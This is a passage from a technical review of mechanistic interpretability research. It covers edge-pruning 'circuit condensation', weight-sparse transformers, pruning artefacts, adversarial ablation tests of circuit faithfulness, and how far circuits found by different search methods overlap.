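x_r = Σ [ z·a_w + (1 − z)·ã_w ]

where the sum runs over all earlier writers w. Here a_w is what w writes on the original prompt, and ã_w is what it writes on the corrupted one. Closing an edge is thus resample ablation of a single connection, and the same writer can still send its true activation to other readers.

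Training starts with every edge open and repeats four steps:

1. Rank the open edges by a gradient-based estimate of how much closing each one would matter.
2. Close the lowest-ranked 30%.
3. Train a LoRA adapter for up to 500 steps, with the original weights frozen, until the model with closed edges reproduces the original model's output probabilities.
4. Check the result on held-out data. If it fails, restore the last accepted state and try a smaller cut, down to 5% of the open edges.

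A cut has to pass three checks. The first two require task accuracy to stay within five percentage points of the original, once with the chosen edges closed and once with all edges open. The third, the capability limit, allows the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) on a mixed set of other prompts to rise by at most 5% with all edges open. Senthil Kumar chose a hard limit because performance often holds steady for many rounds and then collapses after one cut, and a soft penalty could allow that collapse in exchange for a smaller circuit.

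The experiments covered eight models and four behaviours: IOI, subject–verb agreement, repeating a pattern seen earlier in the text (induction), and completing Python documentation. Without weight updates, the same loop gave larger circuits in 29 of the 32 cases, by a factor of 7.4 on average. Ordinary fine-tuning on the task, followed by a standard circuit search, gave circuits 4.7 times larger than the loop's and raised perplexity by 37%, far beyond the limit. So updating the weights helps a good deal, but most of the reduction requires training while the edges are closed.

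Senthil Kumar also trained all the gates and the adapter together, with a penalty on the number of open edges. This method found no acceptable circuit in 20 of the 32 cases. In five of the other 12, it found a smaller circuit than the loop did. Senthil Kumar tried only five penalty settings in most cases, so a wider search might do better.

The 5% capability limit gives less protection than it appears to. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia text not used in training, rose by a median of 9% and at worst by about 70%. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell by five to seven points. The limit also left several models with circuits of hundreds of edges, because it stopped the pruning while accuracy on Python documentation was still perfect.

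These results partly address Gupta's objection. Circuit size barely depended on model size, and the median run took about three hours on one GPU. The loop avoids the exponential growth by scoring all edges with gradients and then testing the closed edges only all together, not in every combination.

### Whether the closed edges still have an effect

The third step of the loop closely resembles a strictness loss because it resamples everything outside the current circuit and trains the model to keep its output the same. Unlike SIIT with random sampling, it resamples all the closed edges in every step, so it does not penalize two outside contributions that cancel each other. In ordinary use, all the edges are open again.

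Senthil Kumar tested the finished circuits in two ways. The table gives medians over all models and seeds. The last column compares the adapted model's output probabilities when only the circuit is open with those when every edge is open.

| Behaviour | Accuracy, all edges open | Accuracy, circuit closed | Accuracy, equally many random edges closed | KL divergence, everything else closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
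| IOI | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.048 |
| Agreement | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.254 |
| Induction | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.081 |
| Python documentation | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.089 |

Closing the circuit reduces accuracy to zero, so the remaining edges can't perform the task by themselves. However, the closed circuit still passes on activations from the corrupted prompt, which favour a wrong answer. The result therefore shows that the other edges can't override those activations, but they may still contribute when the circuit works normally.

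The last column is more relevant to leakage, because closing the outside edges would give a divergence of zero if they had no effect. The divergence is small for IOI and five times larger for agreement, where closing the outside edges slightly improved accuracy over the original model, from 0.764 to 0.777. Senthil Kumar suggests that closing them can remove pathways that distract the model from the right answer, and such pathways are a form of leakage. Closing random edges also lowered the agreement score by 12 points. Most of those edges must have been outside the circuit, since even the largest agreement circuit has less than a third of its model's edges.

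An earlier version of the experiments, which treated each attention layer as one component, measured how much of the full model's preference for the right answer the circuit recovered. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the circuit was 96% accurate but recovered only 58% of the preference. If "full model" means the adapted model with all edges open, as it does in the table, the closed edges supplied the other 42%. Accuracy didn't reflect this gap because the right name still came first.

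The choice of corrupted prompt also hides some influence. For IOI, the corrupted version of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" replaces only the second "John" with a third name. These models read from left to right, so every activation in the first clause is the same in both runs. Closing an edge there therefore changes nothing, whatever the edge does. This may be why the condensed circuit lacks the published circuit's previous-token heads, which act in the first clause. Gao and colleagues similarly warn that swaps between paired prompts fail to detect components that copy a variable name if both prompts contain that name.

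Senthil Kumar tested the circuit's interior by taking the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, swapping their signal between prompts, and checking whether the answer changed as the published account of IOI predicts. It did in 93.0% of cases for the condensed circuit, 73.5% for an equally accurate circuit found with frozen weights, and 64.5% for the unmodified model. Swapping randomly chosen edges produced the predicted answer only 3% of the time. The gap between the two circuits may partly reflect their sizes, since the condensed circuit has 58 edges and the other has 256. Like interchange intervention accuracy, this interchange test covers only nodes with an assigned role.

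The condensed IOI circuit used 24 heads, 17 of which were among the 26 in the published circuit, so training had made a somewhat different circuit sufficient. Anders and Garriga-Alonso had proposed the harder goal of making the known circuit produce the behaviour and preventing all other components from influencing it.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Another approach is to remove most of a model's connections before looking for a circuit. Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code and, after each update, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. One component can't influence another unless a path of nonzero weights connects them, so sparsity removes many of the routes by which components outside a circuit could influence the behaviour.

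They looked for circuits made of units much smaller than heads and MLP blocks, such as single neurons and single attention-head channels. For each of 20 simple tasks, a pruning algorithm learned which units to keep, searching for the smallest set that could still do the task with all other units fixed at their average activation. At equal performance, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models.

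One circuit determines whether a Python string should end with a single or double quotation mark. Two neurons in the first MLP block detect a quotation mark and identify its kind. An attention head in a later layer finds the mark and copies its kind to the end of the string. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses nine. The other 32 could still carry influence from outside the circuit, but they are few enough to inspect one by one. By comparison, the six main channels of a circuit for counting nested brackets have 283 connections.

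There is good evidence that the bracket circuit is real. It averages a bracket signal over all the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The complete, unpruned model made this mistake. They also found that deleting a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on the circuit's task.

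The pruning procedure used by Gao and colleagues could hide the influence of units outside the circuit. After choosing the circuit's units, it rescales and shifts the model's final scores to fit the task. If outside units had supplied half of the preference for the right answer, rescaling could restore that half, and the circuit would appear to work without them. Gao and colleagues write that it is unclear whether this step is principled in general.

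Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than ordinary models of the same ability, so the method can't produce a leading language model. As a partial solution, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned translations between their activations at each layer. Changing a unit in the sparse model then shifted the dense model's behaviour in the expected direction. This is preliminary evidence that the two models compute similar things, but it doesn't show that the rest of the dense model is uninvolved.

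### Circuits that exist only after pruning

In a 2026 replication, a researcher trained weight-sparse models on simple English stories and confirmed that they usually have smaller circuits than dense models. The circuits also looked interpretable, but the researcher then found several signs that they did not describe what the full models were doing.

Pruning can find a circuit for a task that the full model had no reason to do. The clearest example uses a nonsense version of a pronoun task. The ordinary task was to continue a sentence such as "when Rita went home," with "she" or "he". In the nonsense version, the correct continuation was "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 units that did this with more than 95% accuracy. The ordinary task needed about 10 units.

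In the full model, one attention head focused on the name. In the pruned circuit for the real task, the same head spread its attention uniformly over the sentence, which was enough because the circuit kept only channels that respond almost exclusively to names. Some units changed meaning, including one that was active for men's names in the full model and for women's names after pruning.

Another test used sentences with two people, in which the right pronoun depended on the first person's gender. During pruning, the two always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by using the opposite of the second person's gender. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target performance, but many of those produced circuits that relied only on this shortcut. These circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when both people had the same gender. The full model was right 81% of the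 time on such sentences, so it can't have been relying on the shortcut.

These failures don't necessarily apply to the circuits of Gao and colleagues. The replication replaced pruned units with zeros because this gave smaller circuits than averages did, though the researcher later thought averages might have been more faithful. But both versions share the underlying weakness that pruning searches a vast number of combinations for one that gives the right answers.

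An invented example shows how the search can go wrong. Suppose one unit in the full model pushes towards "when" after a woman's name with a strength of 4, and another pushes against it with the same strength. The two cancel, so the full model never produces this nonsense answer. If pruning keeps the first unit and deletes the second, the circuit outputs "when". Its behaviour then depends on the absence of a unit that was supposed to be irrelevant.

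### Letting an adversary choose the ablations

The usual test of a circuit ablates everything outside it at once. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a standard version with mean ablation:

faithfulness = E[m(C) − m(∅)] / E[m(M) − m(∅)]

Here m is a measure of performance, M is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A companion score, completeness, is computed with the circuit ablated and the rest of the model left running. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

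A circuit can get both scores exactly right even when nodes outside it affect the answer. Suppose the circuit adds 1 to the score for the right answer, an outside node p adds 3, and another outside node q subtracts 3. The answer is right if the total is positive, and ablating a node sets its contribution to 0.

| p | q | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 1 + 3 − 3 = 1 | Right |
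| Ablated | Ablated | 1 | Right |
| Active | Ablated | 1 + 3 = 4 | Right |
| Ablated | Active | 1 − 3 = −2 | **Wrong** |

The full model and the circuit both score 1, so faithfulness is 1. Ablating the circuit leaves 3 − 3 = 0, so completeness is 0. The circuit would also pass the checks in *Circuit Condensation*, because they cover only the first two rows.

A stricter test uses an optimisation procedure, the adversary, to find the combination of outside nodes whose ablation raises the loss most. In this example, the adversary would ablate p and leave q active. The test would also reject the nonsense circuit immediately, because ablating nothing is one of the options and the full model doesn't do the nonsense task. It might miss the pronoun shortcut, which gives the right answer on every sentence used for pruning and can only be detected with different sentences.

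Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, used an adversary of this kind to split a model's weight matrices into simple parts. For each input, a trained function gives every part an importance g between 0 and 1. The adversary then chooses a multiplier m between g and 1 for each part, so a part with g = 1 stays unchanged, while a part with g = 0 can be left alone, weakened or removed. The loss is the KL divergence between the original model's output and the output with these multipliers applied. Training uses both random multipliers and adversarial ones, which gradient ascent adjusts to maximize the loss.

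Without some restriction, the adversary could break a faithful circuit by exploiting noise. Suppose each of the 118 heads outside the IOI circuit adds 0.1 or −0.1 to the score at random on each input, and the circuit adds 3. If the adversary could choose which heads to keep separately for every input, it would keep only the 59 or so that were negative, and their total of about −5.9 would reverse the answer. If it must make one choice for a large batch, the heads it keeps are positive about as often as they are negative. Their total on each input typically stays within about 1.1 of zero, so the circuit's 3 nearly always outweighs it. The adversary therefore has to make one choice for the whole batch, as it did in the evaluation by Bushnaq and colleagues.

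Their results show how much stricter the test is than random ablation. The model has 67 million parameters and an ordinary prediction loss of 2.71, which random multipliers raised only to 2.84. With adversarial ones, the KL divergence from the original output depended on how long the adversary searched:

| Steps of gradient ascent | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
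| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give at most 10.8. Certain combinations of the parts that the method labels unimportant can therefore ruin the output. Bushnaq and colleagues say that the decomposition is not robust to 160 steps or more, but add that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable. They don't establish how many steps a faithful decomposition ought to withstand, so a pass or a failure means little unless the number of steps is reported.

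SIIT's random 50% sampling tests the same kind of subsets, and in the example with p and q it would find the wrong answer in a quarter of its steps. But if a failure appears only when 20 particular nodes are resampled together, random sampling selects all 20 about once in a million steps. An adversary can find that combination much sooner if each additional ablation raises the loss a little. If the loss stays flat until the last node changes, gradient ascent has no slope to follow and may also miss the failure.

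The adversary also takes more compute. SIIT needs one extra forward and backward pass per step, while a 20-step adversary needs about 20 before each weight update. A reasonable compromise would be to train with random subsets and use an adversary to test the finished model. Bushnaq and colleagues kept the original model's weights fixed, so their experiments don't show whether adversarial training could make a network stop using its non-circuit nodes.

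### Components outside a discovered circuit

All these tests assume that researchers know which components are outside the circuit. Li and Subramani found that for circuits made of heads and MLP blocks, the answer depends heavily on the search method. The circuits that two methods found for the same task shared only 23% of the components that either method selected. With one of these methods, the circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. A penalty based on one method's circuit would therefore often train components to have no effect even though the other method includes them in the circuit.

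They also compared each circuit with randomly chosen components from outside it, matched in number and type. Ablating the circuit usually did more damage, so the searches do find important components. But for a Boolean logic task the difference was small, which suggests that the task depends nearly as much on components outside the circuit as on those inside. The matching can't always have been exact. In Gemma 2 2B, one method found circuits of about 20 components, almost all of them MLP blocks. The model has only 26 MLP blocks, so too few remained outside the circuit for a matched set.

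Li and Subramani then separated the components that belonged to only one of two tasks' circuits. These were clearly specific only for addition, where removing them reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. For the remaining tasks, removing them harmed other tasks at least as much as their own. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of those were MLP blocks. Blocks shared by several tasks can't be silenced just because they lie outside another task's circuit. Training would have to remove their influence on that task while preserving what they do for the others, which is much harder than in an *InterpBench* model with a single task.

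Circuits built from smaller units are more specific to a task but less stable across examples. When Li and Subramani built circuits from individual neurons, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by 27 to 29 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. But the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of the important neurons in a typical example. A fixed circuit containing only the recurring neurons would therefore exclude most of the neurons important to that example.
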